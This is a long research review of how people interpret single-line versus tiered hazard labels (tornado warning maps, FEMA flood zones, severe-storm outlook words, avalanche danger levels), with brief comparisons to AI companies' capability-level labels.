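Some participants saw a short outline, some a long one, and others one of four probability maps, three of them coloured. The airport was at one of four distances from the storm, and the chance of a tornado at each distance varied between storms. With an outline alone, people sensibly protected the airport less often the further away it was, by about 25 percentage points per step. But they couldn't tell which storms were likely to produce a tornado, because the outline looked the same either way.

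The two lengths of outline also partly test whether boundaries exaggerate contrasts, as they do when people judge the lengths of lines. The short outline ended between the second and third locations, while the long one covered all four. If the boundary created the contrast, protection should have fallen more steeply between those two locations with the short outline, but the fall was statistically indistinguishable with either outline. People seem to have sorted the four locations into "near" and "far" without relying on the line. The long outline raised protection at the furthest location but lowered it at the nearest, where the danger was greatest.

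When a warning line doesn't help people compare places inside it, they look for other cues, which can mislead them. Senkbeil and colleagues showed 1,023 residents of the south-eastern United States a radar image of a storm heading for two places. One was in the path of the brightest colours, which mark the heaviest rain and hail, and the other was in the path of the hook-shaped echo, where a tornado was most likely. People worried more about the first place, and their answers were not significantly different when a warning outline surrounded both places.

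People can also mistake what a line encloses. The hurricane forecast cone marks where a storm may travel, but Broad and colleagues (2007), cited by Gulacsik and colleagues, found that many people think it shows the area the winds will cover. Someone who reads it this way is likely to treat the cone's edge as the limit of danger, although a storm travelling along that edge would bring strong winds well beyond it. According to Senkbeil and colleagues, research on the cone generally finds that people do understand that the risk is highest near the centre line. These findings are about how people read the cone, and do not establish that a tiered map would serve them better.

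### What a graded map changes

In the airport experiment, people with probability maps protected more often than people with outlines when the chance of a tornado was above 50%, and less often when it was below. The difference is clearest at the two middle distances. At the second-nearest location, the chance was 40%, so protecting the airport was the wrong choice, but 59% of people with an outline did it, compared with 45% of those with a probability map. At the third location, the chance was 55%, so protecting was right, and 52% of people with an outline did it, compared with 66% of those with a probability map. Everyone in these two comparisons had also heard whether the chance was "high" or "low".

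Even when people were shown the probability, they paid attention to distance. When the chance was 40%, they protected the airport 45% of the time at the second location but only 26% of the time at the third and fourth. The correct answer was the same at every location, so this was an error, which the probability map reduced but did not eliminate.

Miran, Ling and colleagues tested a map with five tiers in *Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*. They recruited 50 people in public places in Akron, Ohio, and showed each person every design in random order. On the tiered maps, colours marked five bands of probability along the tornado's expected path. The other maps had a plain outline around a similar area. Participants were told where the tornado was and how long it would take to arrive, then rated their concern from 1 to 7 at various points on the map.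 The table gives the average ratings for the five-colour map and the outline. The outline's figures come from the corresponding positions along the path.

| Chance of being hit | Concern with five tiers | Concern with one outline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 6.42 | 5.85 |
| 60% to 80% | 6.05 | 5.51 |
| 20% to 40% | 4.63 | 5.06 |
| 0% to 20% | 3.99 | 4.38 |

The differences were statistically significant in the top two tiers but not in the middle. In the lowest tier, the drop was significant only on versions of the map with a blue background, where concern was 3.65 with tiers and 4.59 with an outline.

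Intended action changed more than concern did. In the top tier, 96% of people shown a tiered map said they would take shelter immediately, compared with 76% of those shown an outline. In the next tier, the figures were 77% and 47%. In the outermost tier, the tiered map did not significantly change what people said they would do, even where it lowered concern.

These are large effects from a small study. The researchers treated the 600 answers for each position as independent, although they came from 50 people, so the results look more precise than they are. Few tornadoes strike north-east Ohio. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing to shelter, which made it easy to say yes.

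*Tornado Warning Trade-Offs* (Ash, Schumann and Bowser, 2014) had already found a similar pattern in a survey that asked university students to rate their fear and how likely they were to protect themselves. As Senkbeil and colleagues summarise it, the ordinary red outline led more people to say they would act, while shaded designs raised the sense of threat near the centre and lowered it at the edges. Miran and colleagues cite Klockow's 2013 dissertation as an exception that found no significant difference between outlines and probability maps. But the dissertation used the data from the airport experiment, and that experiment's final report gives significant differences at almost every level of probability.

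### When less concern is the right answer

All three tornado experiments found lower concern or less action in the outer tiers. To decide whether this is a mistake, one needs to know what protection costs. If protecting yourself costs C and saves you a loss of L, it is worth doing when the chance of the event, p, satisfies

p > C / L.

In the airport task C was half of L, so people were right to ignore a 40% chance. The probability maps helped most in the outer tiers. People protected the airport from about the same share of tornadoes whichever map they had, but they differed in how often they protected it when no tornado came. The rate of these false alarms was highest with the long outline and lower with the coloured probability maps.

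In a real tornado, going down to the basement takes a few minutes and the possible loss is your life, so C / L is far below 50%. Someone who relaxes at a 15% chance has read the map correctly but may still be making a terrible decision. Senkbeil and colleagues therefore call it an unwanted outcome if people in the lower-risk parts of a warning area ignore the warning, especially as the tornado may not follow the forecast path.

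McPherson and colleagues seem to have had the same worry. They advise forecasters to avoid blue and other cool colours because people chose protection less often where the map used them, although those people were making the right choice in the experiment. The advice makes sense only if real tornadoes require more caution than the task did.

Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, varied where the single line ran. In two experiments, they compared an ordinary outline with five formats that gave probabilities, two in colour and three in numbers alone. People understood the chance of a tornado better with the probability formats and trusted them more. When the outline was drawn at a 10% chance, people given probabilities made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high but fewer where it was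 low, so their decisions were no better overall. When the outline was drawn at about 30%, their decisions were better overall.

This fits the theory that the position of a line can matter more than the number of lines. With the outline at 10%, people understood the hazard better but didn't make better decisions. The errors at low probabilities probably came from people staying put. In interviews for the same research, people with experience of tornadoes said that at a 10% chance they wouldn't take shelter, but would look for more information and pass it on to others.

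An experiment that offers only "shelter" or "don't shelter" can't record that middle response. This puts tiers at a disadvantage, because people with two options and the same costs need only one well-placed line. The tornado experiments may therefore understate how useful extra tiers could be to people with more options, such as home buyers choosing among thousands of houses.

### Words, colours and percentages

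The Weather Service already uses words to mark tiers. A tornado "watch" means tornadoes are possible in or near an area, and a "warning" means one is imminent or under way. Forecasters can also attach stronger wording to a warning when they are more certain. McPherson and colleagues imitated this by telling half their participants that there was a "high chance" of a tornado if the probability was above 50%, and a "low chance" if it was below.

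Those few words made a big difference to people with a plain outline. At the third location, they protected the airport 52% of the time after hearing "high chance" and 24% after "low chance". At the second, the figures were 84% and 59%. A "high chance" at the third location had about as much effect as moving the airport one step closer to the storm. People with outlines also trusted the forecast slightly more when it came with words, rating their trust at 6.3 out of 10 instead of 6.0.

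The researchers switched the wording from "low" to "high" at exactly the point where the best decision changed, so participants who did what the words implied would have chosen correctly every time. Real labels rarely have this advantage. A forecaster can't choose one switching point that suits a whole town, because a family in a mobile home should act at a different probability than a family with a basement.

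Gulacsik and colleagues compared words, colours and numbers in a harder task. They asked 489 students at the University of Washington to respond to 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Some students saw "watch" and "warning" labels, some saw colours, and others saw a percentage or a range of percentages. Students lost 303 points if they went to a shelter at the first update and 1,500 if a tornado caught them, so sheltering then was worthwhile if the chance of being caught was above about 20%. The researchers had wondered whether numbers would be too hard to follow when the forecast kept changing.

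Students with percentages understood the forecasts best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Students with colours trusted the forecasts least and overestimated the chance of a tornado by more than students with any other format. They also mistakenly took the colours as a sign of how strong the tornado would be, although they had been told in the instructions that all the storms would have similar winds.

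*The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making*, a master's thesis on the same comparison, found that the "watch" and "warning" labels produced the most cautious decisions, with people taking shelter most often. But percentages were better at getting people to take shelter at the right times. AI companies' capability levels are more like the labels than the percentages, because they describe a danger in words and give no probability. However, none of these experiments used AI labels, and a student in a simulation learns within minutes whether the tornado came.

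The confusion over colours is not limited to students. *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues, 2020), an early account of the experiments by Qin and colleagues, reports that people recruited through Mechanical Turk also overestimated the chance of a tornado when they saw colours, and confused likelihood with severity. People may not even rank unexplained colours in the right order. In a study of the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States once used, cited by Gulacsik and colleagues, 58% of people ranked the colours differently from the official scale.

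Yet colours improved decisions in the airport experiment. People whose probability map had no colour raised about as many false alarms as people with outlines, and those with coloured maps raised fewer, probably because pale or cool colours at the edge of the map calmed them, which was the right response in that task. The same colours could easily do harm where a 20% chance is worth acting on. People's preferences are also a poor guide to choosing a format. In the study by Miran and colleagues, 84% of participants preferred the five-colour map without a blue background and nobody chose the outline, but a different set of colours left Gulacsik's students less trusting than any other format did.

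Most of these experiments change several things at once. A graded map has more boundaries than an outline and also gives probabilities that the outline leaves out, so the results can't show how many tiers are enough. Research on alarms for machine operators comes closer to showing this. Miran and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), who compared an on-off alarm with alarms that had several stages for different likelihoods. Participants made fewer wrong decisions as the number of stages increased.

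Another alarm experiment suggests a limit to that gain. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they were busy with another task. About 90% of the participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, which isn't the best policy. If an alarm is genuine 75% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who always responds will be right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random three-quarters of the alarms will be right only about 63% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If people treat a middle tier in the same way, some will act and others won't, even when the same choice would be best for them all.

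## Surveys of what people think zone and level labels mean

The experiments showed people a map or a forecast and usually explained it. In ordinary life, many people have never looked up their flood zone, and nobody tells them what the words in a storm forecast mean. Surveys about labels already in use show how well the public understands them under those conditions.

People in these surveys make five kinds of mistakes. They may not know which side of a line they live on, may take "outside" to mean "safe", and may misread how often the hazard strikes. These three mistakes can happen even with a single threshold. Only tiers can lead people to put the labels in the wrong order or assume that the steps between them are equal. People can therefore misunderstand tiers in more ways, but how much that matters depends on how common and how serious each mistake is.

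### Not knowing the zone

The most detailed figures come from Fannie Mae's *Consumer Flood Risk Awareness and Insurance Study* (2022). The company, which buys home loans from American lenders, surveyed 3,533 adults online in November and December 2020. It matched members of a survey panel to their addresses, so it knew which zone each person lived in. Of these, 1,216 lived in the high-risk zone, inside the 1% line. Another 1,597 lived in the medium-risk zone, nearly all of them between the 1% and 0.2% lines. The other 720 lived in "adjacent" areas, which are low-lying, within 1,500 feet of water and outside both zones.

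Fannie Mae asked people which FEMA flood zone they thought their home was in.

| Answer | High-risk zone | Medium-risk zone | Adjacent area |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 100-year floodplain | 37% | 11% | 8% |
| In the 500-year floodplain | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Near a flood zone | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Not near any flood zone | 13% | 43% | 36% |
| Don't know | 14% | 18% | 15% |

Overall, 84% of people thought they knew which flood zone they lived in. In the high-risk zone (the 100-year floodplain), 37% were right. In the medium-risk zone (the 500-year floodplain), 5% were right, and twice as many thought they lived in the 100-year floodplain. People in the high-risk zone were about as likely to answer "500-year floodplain" as people in the medium-risk zone, so that answer is almost no guide to where someone lives. The answer "100-year floodplain" is a much better guide, because people in that floodplain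 gave it over three times as often as people outside it.

If one scored the same answers as though FEMA drew only the 1% line, everyone in the medium-risk zone would count as outside it, and 72% of them would be right instead of 5%, though their homes would be just as likely to flood. Tests of whether people know their zone therefore favour schemes with fewer tiers, partly because people have less to know.

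The question's wording may also have lowered the scores. The answer options named the 100-year and 500-year floodplains, and someone who knew their house was in "Zone X" might not have recognised it in that list. Fannie Mae suggests in a commentary on the survey that the letter codes are part of the problem. The flood insurance programme requires official communications to use codes such as AE instead of plain words such as "high risk".

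Only 24% of people in the middle zone said they had received information about flood risk when they moved in, compared with 42% in the high-risk zone, where lenders have to give notice. The 5% figure is therefore mostly evidence that the middle label doesn't reach people. It can't be used to estimate how many would misread the label if they saw it, and whether an extra tier is worth having depends on that share.

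In Fannie Mae's survey, about 26% of respondents from racial and ethnic minorities in the high-risk zone knew their zone, compared with 40% of non-Hispanic white respondents there. Fannie Mae had to combine all minorities into one group to get enough responses, and calls these findings initial.

Researchers at the University of Vermont compared 953 US residents' views of their own flood risk with the zones on FEMA's maps. Nearly half agreed with the map, and over 27% were unsure. Among those living in a floodplain, 57% thought their risk was lower than FEMA did and 29% were unsure, so at most 14% agreed. Most of the agreement must therefore have come from people outside the floodplain, who could match the map by assuming their risk was low. *Bridging the Gap* (Khan, Zia and colleagues, 2025), a brief on the same study, also reports that floodplain residents rate their risk below FEMA's designation,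 but it counts 923 respondents.

The 14% and 37% figures for Fannie Mae's high-risk zone don't necessarily conflict. People can know they live in the 100-year floodplain and still believe the map overstates their own risk. Some of them will be right, for instance if their house stands on high foundations.

An older survey is harder to interpret. In the summer of 2013, FEMA interviewed 1,022 people by telephone and found that three in ten thought their community was at risk of flooding, but only 10% thought their home was. Many of the other 90% were probably right, because the interviewers dialled random numbers across the country and most Americans live outside the floodplain. Of those who thought their community was at risk, 52% said that local officials told them about flood risk at least once a year, compared with 23% of the rest. This suggests that hearing about floods makes people more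 aware of the risk, though officials may also talk about floods more often in places that flood.

Seeing a flood map may make people feel considerably better informed about where flooding could happen. Houston, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Hazard Maps and Trust of Flood Controls*, analysed answers from 201 residents in the 2014 experiment in Newport Beach, California, that compared FEMA's one-colour map with a map shaded by depth. Residents rated how well they knew where flooding could happen on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from 5.2 before they saw a map to 6.0 afterwards, when it was 5.8 for those who saw FEMA's map and 6.2 for those who saw the shaded one. The biggest gains were among adults under 40, poorer households and people who had moved in recently. The average for adults under 40 rose from 3.8 to 5.6, which almost closed the gap with older residents.

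Even a plain outline made people feel much better informed, and shading added a bit more. But nobody asked residents to identify which streets would flood. In Fannie Mae's survey, most people felt sure of their zone, but most were wrong, so these ratings may measure confidence more than knowledge.

### Taking "outside" to mean "safe"

Some people know their flood zone but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Much of Spanos Park West, a housing development in Stockton, California, lies below sea level, but a levee protects it against the 100-year flood, so it is officially outside the floodplain. For *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, Ludy and Kondolf (2012) mailed a questionnaire to 500 households there and received 114 usable replies. FEMA classes land behind such a levee as "moderate" risk, but 59% of respondents described their flood risk as "low" and 6% said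 they had none.

Some of them had looked into it. One wrote, "We are in a FEMA Zone-X", and added that levees protected them. Two had asked their estate agent whether the house was in a floodplain, and the agent had correctly said no. Most respondents had a university degree, so poor schooling can't explain the result. Fewer than a quarter of the households replied, and the researchers did not check whether the others would have answered differently.

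People in Fannie Mae's medium-risk zone felt safer than people in the adjacent areas, even though their zone is in a more dangerous tier on the map. In the medium-risk zone, 39% said their home was at no risk of flooding, compared with 29% in the adjacent areas. Similarly, 35% in the medium-risk zone and 23% in the adjacent areas thought there was "really no chance at all" of a flood in the next year. Fannie Mae chose the adjacent areas for their closeness to water, so people there may judge their risk by the river or bay they can see. But according to the University of Vermont, some people who live near water overestimate their risk and others underestimate it.

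Fannie Mae also asked people without flood insurance why they had none. In the medium-risk zone, 62% said they didn't live in a high-risk flood zone, which was true, though FEMA would still call their risk moderate. In the high-risk zone, 38% of the uninsured gave the same reason, although it was false. Fannie Mae's summary presents the 38% as if it covered everyone in that zone, but it applies only to the 427 uninsured respondents there.

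Susan Crawford, a former Harvard law professor who writes about climate, told ABC News that the public sees federal flood maps as "binary representations of risk", with people inside a flood zone thinking they should get insurance and people outside thinking they don't need to. A survey in Phoenix, Arizona, fits this description. Flores, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Perceptions of Flood Risk in FEMA and Federally-Overlooked Flood Zones*, found that people in flood zones missing from the federal maps thought their risk was lower. This could be because they trust the maps, or because lenders don't send them any warning.

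FEMA's maps have had a middle tier for decades, yet people just outside the 1% line still commonly think they are in no danger. This barely tests whether a middle tier can help, because only 5% of the tier's residents can name it. A well-publicised one might do better, since a middle tier should help people see that they are still in some danger.

Tiers can make the mistake less serious, because a household just outside the 0.2% line has a much smaller chance of flooding than one just outside the 1% line. They can't eliminate it, because people outside the lowest tier may still feel completely safe.

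### Misreading how often floods come

FEMA draws its flood zone lines by flood frequency, and the usual names for them are easy to misunderstand. In the Stockton survey, 34% of respondents said they were familiar with the term "100-year flood", but only three people (2.6%) defined it correctly. Respondents most often gave some version of the idea that a major flood comes every hundred years.

The mistake is most dangerous just after a flood. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) compares it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event is less likely because it has just happened. Someone at the 1% line who has recently been flooded still has about a 10% chance of another flood within ten years, or a higher chance if the climate is making floods more frequent, but may think the next one is a lifetime away.

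Living through a flood doesn't seem to teach people what "100-year flood" means. *A once-in-one-hundred-year event?* (2021) reports a survey about flood terms carried out after Hurricane Harvey, which had led the media to use the phrase often and sometimes wrongly. People who understood independent probabilities, such as repeated coin tosses, interpreted the terms better. Neither education nor having been close to a recent severe flood made a statistically significant difference.

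It isn't clear which wording would describe flood risk better. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, surveyed people inside and outside the official floodplains of a flood-prone community, using four descriptions of the same hazard: a 100-year flood, a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, a flood with a 26% chance of occurring in 30 years, and a map. How well people understood a description did not match how much it persuaded them to worry or want protection. People preferred concrete references. Bell and Tobin also saw potential problems with the 26% version, which the flood insurance programme's consumer website now uses. They called the study preliminary.

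People find it no easier to estimate percentages themselves. When Fannie Mae asked people how likely a flood was to affect their home in the next year, 42% of those in the high-risk zone said less than 1%, which is below the zone's minimum. Another 35% chose 2% or more, and some of them will have been right, because the zone has no upper limit.

In the medium-risk zone, where only 5% of people could name their zone, 27% chose "less than 1%", the answer that fits the map best. In the adjacent areas, 33% chose it too, so it probably just sounded right to people who thought a flood was unlikely.

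A map with one line can cause all of this confusion. A second line adds another term to misread, the "500-year flood," and people who think it means a flood that comes on schedule every 500 years will think it doesn't concern them.

### Putting the labels in the wrong order

People are unlikely to confuse "inside the flood zone" with "outside the flood zone". With several tiers, they have to work out which label is worse. FEMA's letters don't make the order clear, since V is worse than A and A is worse than X, and words can be just as confusing.

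The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes daily severe thunderstorm outlooks that use five risk levels. From lowest to highest, they are Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. For *Colorful Language* (2021), Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues surveyed 3,006 American adults in 2019, chosen to match the census, and asked them to rank the five words by risk. The words were shown in random order. These were the four most common answers.

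| Order, from lowest risk to highest | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High | 16.8% |
| Marginal, Slight, Moderate, Enhanced, High | 12.3% |
| Slight, Marginal, Enhanced, Moderate, High | 7.5% |
| Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate, High (official) | 6.8% |

Five words can go in 120 orders, so random guessing would produce the official one less than 1% of the time. People did much better than that, and over 60% put High at the top. They had trouble ranking Marginal against Slight and Enhanced against Moderate. The four orders in the table differ only within those pairs, and together they account for 43% of respondents. If each pair had been a single tier, all of these people would have been right.

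Until 2014 the scale had only three named levels of risk: Slight, Moderate and High. Emergency managers wanted more detail at the lower end, so the Center added Marginal below Slight and turned the upper part of Slight into Enhanced. Emergency managers and the head of FEMA insisted that Moderate and High stay as they were, because they used those two levels as thresholds in their operations. That left the Center little choice about where to put the new words, which is part of the reason the public ended up with an odd sequence.

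The survey gives a rough idea of how much harder the labels became to rank when their number went from three to five. Ernst and colleagues list the eight most common orders, which cover 59% of respondents, and all eight put Slight before Moderate and Moderate before High. So at least 59% of respondents could put the three old words in the right order, while 6.8% could do it with all five. Guessing can't explain the gap, since it would get three words right 17% of the time.

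This is some of the clearest evidence that adding tiers can make a scale harder to understand. It doesn't prove that five tiers are too many, because the Center could have chosen clearer words. The Center also prints a number from 1 to 5 beside each word. Few people would put those numbers in the wrong order, but respondents saw only the words.

The confusion could lead people to take the wrong precautions. Moderate is the second-highest level, yet counting only the eight most common orders, 41% of respondents put it below Enhanced and 18% put it above. Many people would therefore think a Moderate forecast was milder than an Enhanced one. Being good with numbers helped only a little. Ernst and colleagues estimate that the least numerate people had a 6% chance of giving the official order and the most numerate a 16% chance.

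People did somewhat better with the colours, which run from green through yellow, orange and red to magenta. The most common order people gave, at 15.9%, put red at the top and magenta just below it. The official order was second, at 11.7%. On the real map the colours sit inside one another, which probably makes their order easier to see.

The survey may also underestimate what people know. It had no "don't know" option, and the words and colours started out in random order, so anyone who skipped the question submitted a random answer. These answers would be hard to tell from real mistakes.

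When the Storm Prediction Center revised its outlooks in March 2026, it kept the five words and added "Conditional Intensity Groups" to show how intense the storms could be, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026).

One of these words, High, is also an AI label. Most respondents took it to be the top of the scale, as it is for storms, but in OpenAI's framework High is the lower of two thresholds, below Critical. Someone who reads that a model is "High" and doesn't know that Critical exists could easily think the model has reached the highest level. This is only a guess, because Ernst and colleagues did not include "Critical" in their list, but researchers could check it by asking the public the same kind of ranking question.

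### Assuming equal steps

People who know the order of the tiers can still be wrong about the distances between them. This mistake is possible only with three or more tiers, because two tiers have only one step between them.

North American avalanche forecasters rate danger on a five-level scale. Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023), in *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, analysed 3,195 responses to an online survey of people who travel in the backcountry, away from managed ski slopes. For each level, respondents moved two sliders to show how severe the conditions would be, from 0 for no hazard to 100 for widespread, large avalanches that reach the valley floor. About 65% of respondents saw the danger as rising in a straight line. Avalanche scientists think it rises more like an exponential curve, with each step bigger than the last.

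Skiers who assume that danger rises by the same amount with each level can be too cautious or too bold. Suppose the danger actually doubles with each level, so that the five levels stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A skier who has a good idea of the lowest and highest levels, and spaces the others evenly between them, will put the middle level at 8.5, more than twice its real value, and be too cautious there. A skier who knows only the two lowest levels, and assumes that the danger keeps rising by the same amount, will put the top level at 5, less than a third of its real value, and be too bold there.

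This misunderstanding may not affect many decisions at the top of the scale, however, because most respondents said they avoid the backcountry at the two highest ratings regardless of how they thought the scale was spaced. The spacing matters more at lower ratings, where skiers are still deciding whether to go and which slopes to choose. The sliders may also have exaggerated the problem, since a scale from 0 to 100 encourages people to spread five levels evenly along it.

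With a single threshold, people can't misjudge the steps between levels, but they also don't learn how much the risk varies. Homeowners who know only that they are inside the 1% line can't tell whether their yearly chance of flooding is 1% or 10%. Tiers give them some indication, even if they misjudge the size of the steps.

Avalanche services in Europe also use five levels, and they have decided to keep the levels but rewrite the descriptions. Avalanche.report's *Join in* invites the public to take a survey about the new wording, which is meant to be less technical and to make it obvious that a higher level means greater danger. This should help people understand the order of the levels, but to correct the idea that the steps are equal, the descriptions would also have to show how much worse each level is than the one below.

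## How people and agencies behaved under zones and alert scales

A homeowner who has never heard of Zone AE will still buy flood insurance if the bank requires it, and someone who can define a 100-year flood may do nothing to prepare for one. Insurance records, house sales and maps of new building show what people did when FEMA moved a flood zone boundary. The histories of two American alert scales show what happened when officials changed the number of levels.

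A large drawback of the flood records is that most buyers with a mortgage get the label and the duty to insure together. If more people insure inside the 1% line, either could be the reason. The most useful evidence comes from places where one applies without the other.

### Fifteen years of map changes

The broadest study of zones and insurance is a Federal Reserve working paper, *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023). Weill compared the digital flood maps that FEMA released between 2005 and 2019 with scans of the older paper maps, then matched the changes to records of 60 million flood insurance policies. The records don't include addresses, so Weill counted policies by month and by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood.

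FEMA couldn't afford to update the whole country at once, so some tracts got their new maps years before others. Weill compared tracts that had just received a map with tracts still waiting for one that would move their 1% line in the same direction. The estimated effect is the change in the number of insurance policies in the first group minus the change in the second. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rush to insure after a hurricane. The method assumes that the number of policies would have changed in the same way in both groups without the new maps, as it had before the maps arrived.

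The number of flood insurance policies rose by almost 40% where the new map put more homes inside the 1% line, and fell by about 10% after two years where it took homes out. Weill found no detectable change where the line stayed put and FEMA only replaced a paper map with a digital one. The paper maps had been hard to find and read, so this result suggests that making zones easier to look up does not by itself lead more people to insure.

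Weill also estimated the effect separately for 4,795 tracts, comparing each with a weighted average of tracts in the same region that got no new map. The weights were chosen to match the tract's earlier insurance history. More policies changed in tracts where more homes crossed the line, at an estimated rate of 0.17 policies per home. That is about one household starting or dropping insurance for every six homes that crossed, which Weill rounds to one in five. Most households therefore kept doing what they had done before, even though the line has legal force.

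People responded to changes in FEMA's flood zones whether or not the changes were correct. Weill used First Street's flood model as a stand-in for the true hazard. By that standard, FEMA was right to remove about 1.7 million of the 2.4 million homes it took out of the 1% zone, but it left out another 5.2 million that belonged inside. The response was about the same in tracts where most of the changes were correct as in tracts where most were wrong. Because the updates removed more homes than they added, the country ended up with about 100,000 fewer flood insurance policies. The losses were larger in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, where FEMA had removed more homes.

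### Worry or obligation

The average policy cost about $1,012 a year inside the 1% line and $419 outside it. This means people bought more insurance where it had typically become more expensive, either because the new map worried them or because their lenders required it.

Weill found signs of both. The response was slightly stronger in neighbourhoods with more mortgages, as one would expect if lenders were enforcing the duty. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a working paper from the US Treasury's research office, also concludes that mandates increase take-up. But in tracts where the 1% line had moved outwards, the number of policies outside it also rose, although nobody there had to buy one. That number should have fallen, since some insured homes were now inside the line. Weill concludes that people saw the line come closer and grew more worried about their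 own homes.

That conclusion depends on the insurance records listing the right zone for each home. For years, a rule called grandfathering let owners keep their old risk rating after a map changed. If the records list some of these homes under their old zone, part of the apparent rise outside the line came from homes that the new map had put inside it. Weill also found no matching drop in worry where the line moved away from people, though coding errors in the data made that harder to test.

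The 0.2% line offers a cleaner comparison because it carries a label but no duty to insure. If the label alone were enough, moving this line should change how many people insure. Weill found that the effects were small and not statistically significant. Few homes crossed the 0.2% line without a change in the inner line, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Since so few residents know they live in this zone, most probably never heard that the line had moved.

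People just outside the 1% line do insure voluntarily when they have a strong enough reason. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied insurance before and after a large flood. Take-up rose a lot both inside the line and in the area around it. The increase was gone after three years inside the line, but it lasted outside, where insurance was entirely voluntary. Learning about the risk from a flood is expensive, though, because many owners are uninsured when it happens. When hurricanes Sandy, Harvey and Irma struck, fewer than one in three of the buildings they flooded were insured against it, according to Resources for the Future's *Perspectives on Flood Insurance Demand Outside the 100-Year Floodplain*.

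### What buyers pay

House prices give another way to measure the label's effect, because a buyer who takes the zone seriously should offer less. Hino and Burke (2021), in *The effect of information about climate risk on property values*, analysed 5.65 million sales of single-family homes across the United States. They compared each house's price before and after a new map put it inside the 1% line, allowing for changes in the local market. Simply comparing houses inside and outside the line would mislead, because people pay extra to live by the water. When they made that comparison, houses in the flood zone were 1.7% more expensive.

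Hino and Burke followed the same houses over time and found that entering the 1% zone lowered the price by 2.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.2% fall to a 0.1% rise, so the average effect could be close to zero. They calculate that the cost of fully insuring the house would justify a fall of 4.7% to 10.6%, depending on how heavily buyers discount future costs. On average, buyers took off less than the full cost of insurance, so it is hard to argue that the label also frightened them.

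Better-informed buyers reacted more. In states where sellers must disclose the flood zone, past flood damage and flood insurance, the price fell by 4.1%. When the buyer was a business, it fell by 6.9%, about what the insurance cost would justify. The same in-or-out zoning applied to these buyers as to everyone else, so some of the weak response elsewhere probably comes from people who never learned whether the house was in the flood zone, or learned it too late to change their offer.

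Hino and Burke also looked at homes that had newly entered the zone between the 1% and 0.2% lines. Prices of these homes rose by 1.0%, with an interval from a 0.4% fall to a 2.4% rise. Floods are rarer there, so a sensible discount would be smaller, but the interval includes a discount of at most 0.4%. This matches Weill's result for insurance.

As Hino and Burke acknowledge, none of this separates the effect of the label from the effect of the duty to insure inside the 1% line. A delay in New York City helps to separate them. In January 2013, three months after Hurricane Sandy, FEMA published the first version of new flood maps for the city, which had been using maps from 1983. The new maps had not taken full effect when Gibson and Mullins (2020) wrote about them in *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains*. Buyers could therefore see that a home was in the proposed 1% zone before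 the new zone carried a duty to insure.

Among homes that the new maps put in the 1% zone, those that Sandy had not flooded lost about 11% of their value. Those that Sandy had flooded lost about 3% beyond the storm's own effect, and this additional loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This makes sense if the map works as a warning, because buyers already knew that the flooded homes could flood but learned about the risk to the others from the map.

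Buyers may also have been thinking about the premiums they would pay once the maps took effect. Gibson and Mullins built a model of how much people would pay to avoid a given flood risk, and used it to separate the effect of expected premiums from the change in belief. They estimate that at homes Sandy had missed, the maps made buyers think the yearly chance of a flood was 0.27 percentage points higher. That figure depends on assumptions about how much people dislike risk.

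The 11% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because prices in this group had risen unusually fast in 2011 and 2012 before falling back. Gibson and Mullins repeated the analysis with comparison homes whose prices had previously grown at a similar rate, and still found falls of roughly 9% to 13%. But the maps came out soon after part of New York had flooded, and they got prominent press coverage, so the national average of 2.1% is a better guide to the effect of a new map in an ordinary year.

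An insurance premium can also act as a warning. Ge, Lam and Lewis (2025) found that house prices fell by about 2% on average when the government removed flood insurance subsidies, and that the extra premiums don't fully explain the fall. They suggest that higher premiums made buyers more aware of losses that insurance wouldn't cover. If so, FEMA's newer method of pricing each building separately may give owners who ask for a quote a graded warning that the zones don't.

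### Building up to the edge

A single line might also affect where people build. Owners just outside it have no federal duty to insure and face fewer building rules, but their land is still close to the river or the beach. If buyers take "outside" to mean "safe", houses may cluster there, and a rule meant to reduce flood damage would put more homes at risk of flooding. Researchers call this the safe development paradox. Most earlier work on it concerned levees, which can attract building to land that will flood badly if the levee fails.

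In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues looked for the same pattern around the 1% line. In the 2,330 counties with complete flood maps, they divided the land into the area inside the line, eight 250-metre bands outside it, and everything more than two kilometres away. They used national land-cover data to measure how much of each area was developed in 2001 and 2019.

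| Distance from the 1% line | Share of land developed in 2019 | Growth in developed land, 2001 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 6% | 13% |
| 0 to 250 metres outside | 15% | 18% |
| 250 to 500 metres outside | 14% | 17% to 20% |
| More than 2 kilometres outside | 4% | 17% to 20% |

In the study, 24% of all developed land in these counties lies outside the line but within 250 metres of it, more than three times as much as lies inside. Land just outside the line also floods. When Hurricane Florence hit Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 63% of the flooded buildings were inside the line and another 23% were outside it but within 250 metres.

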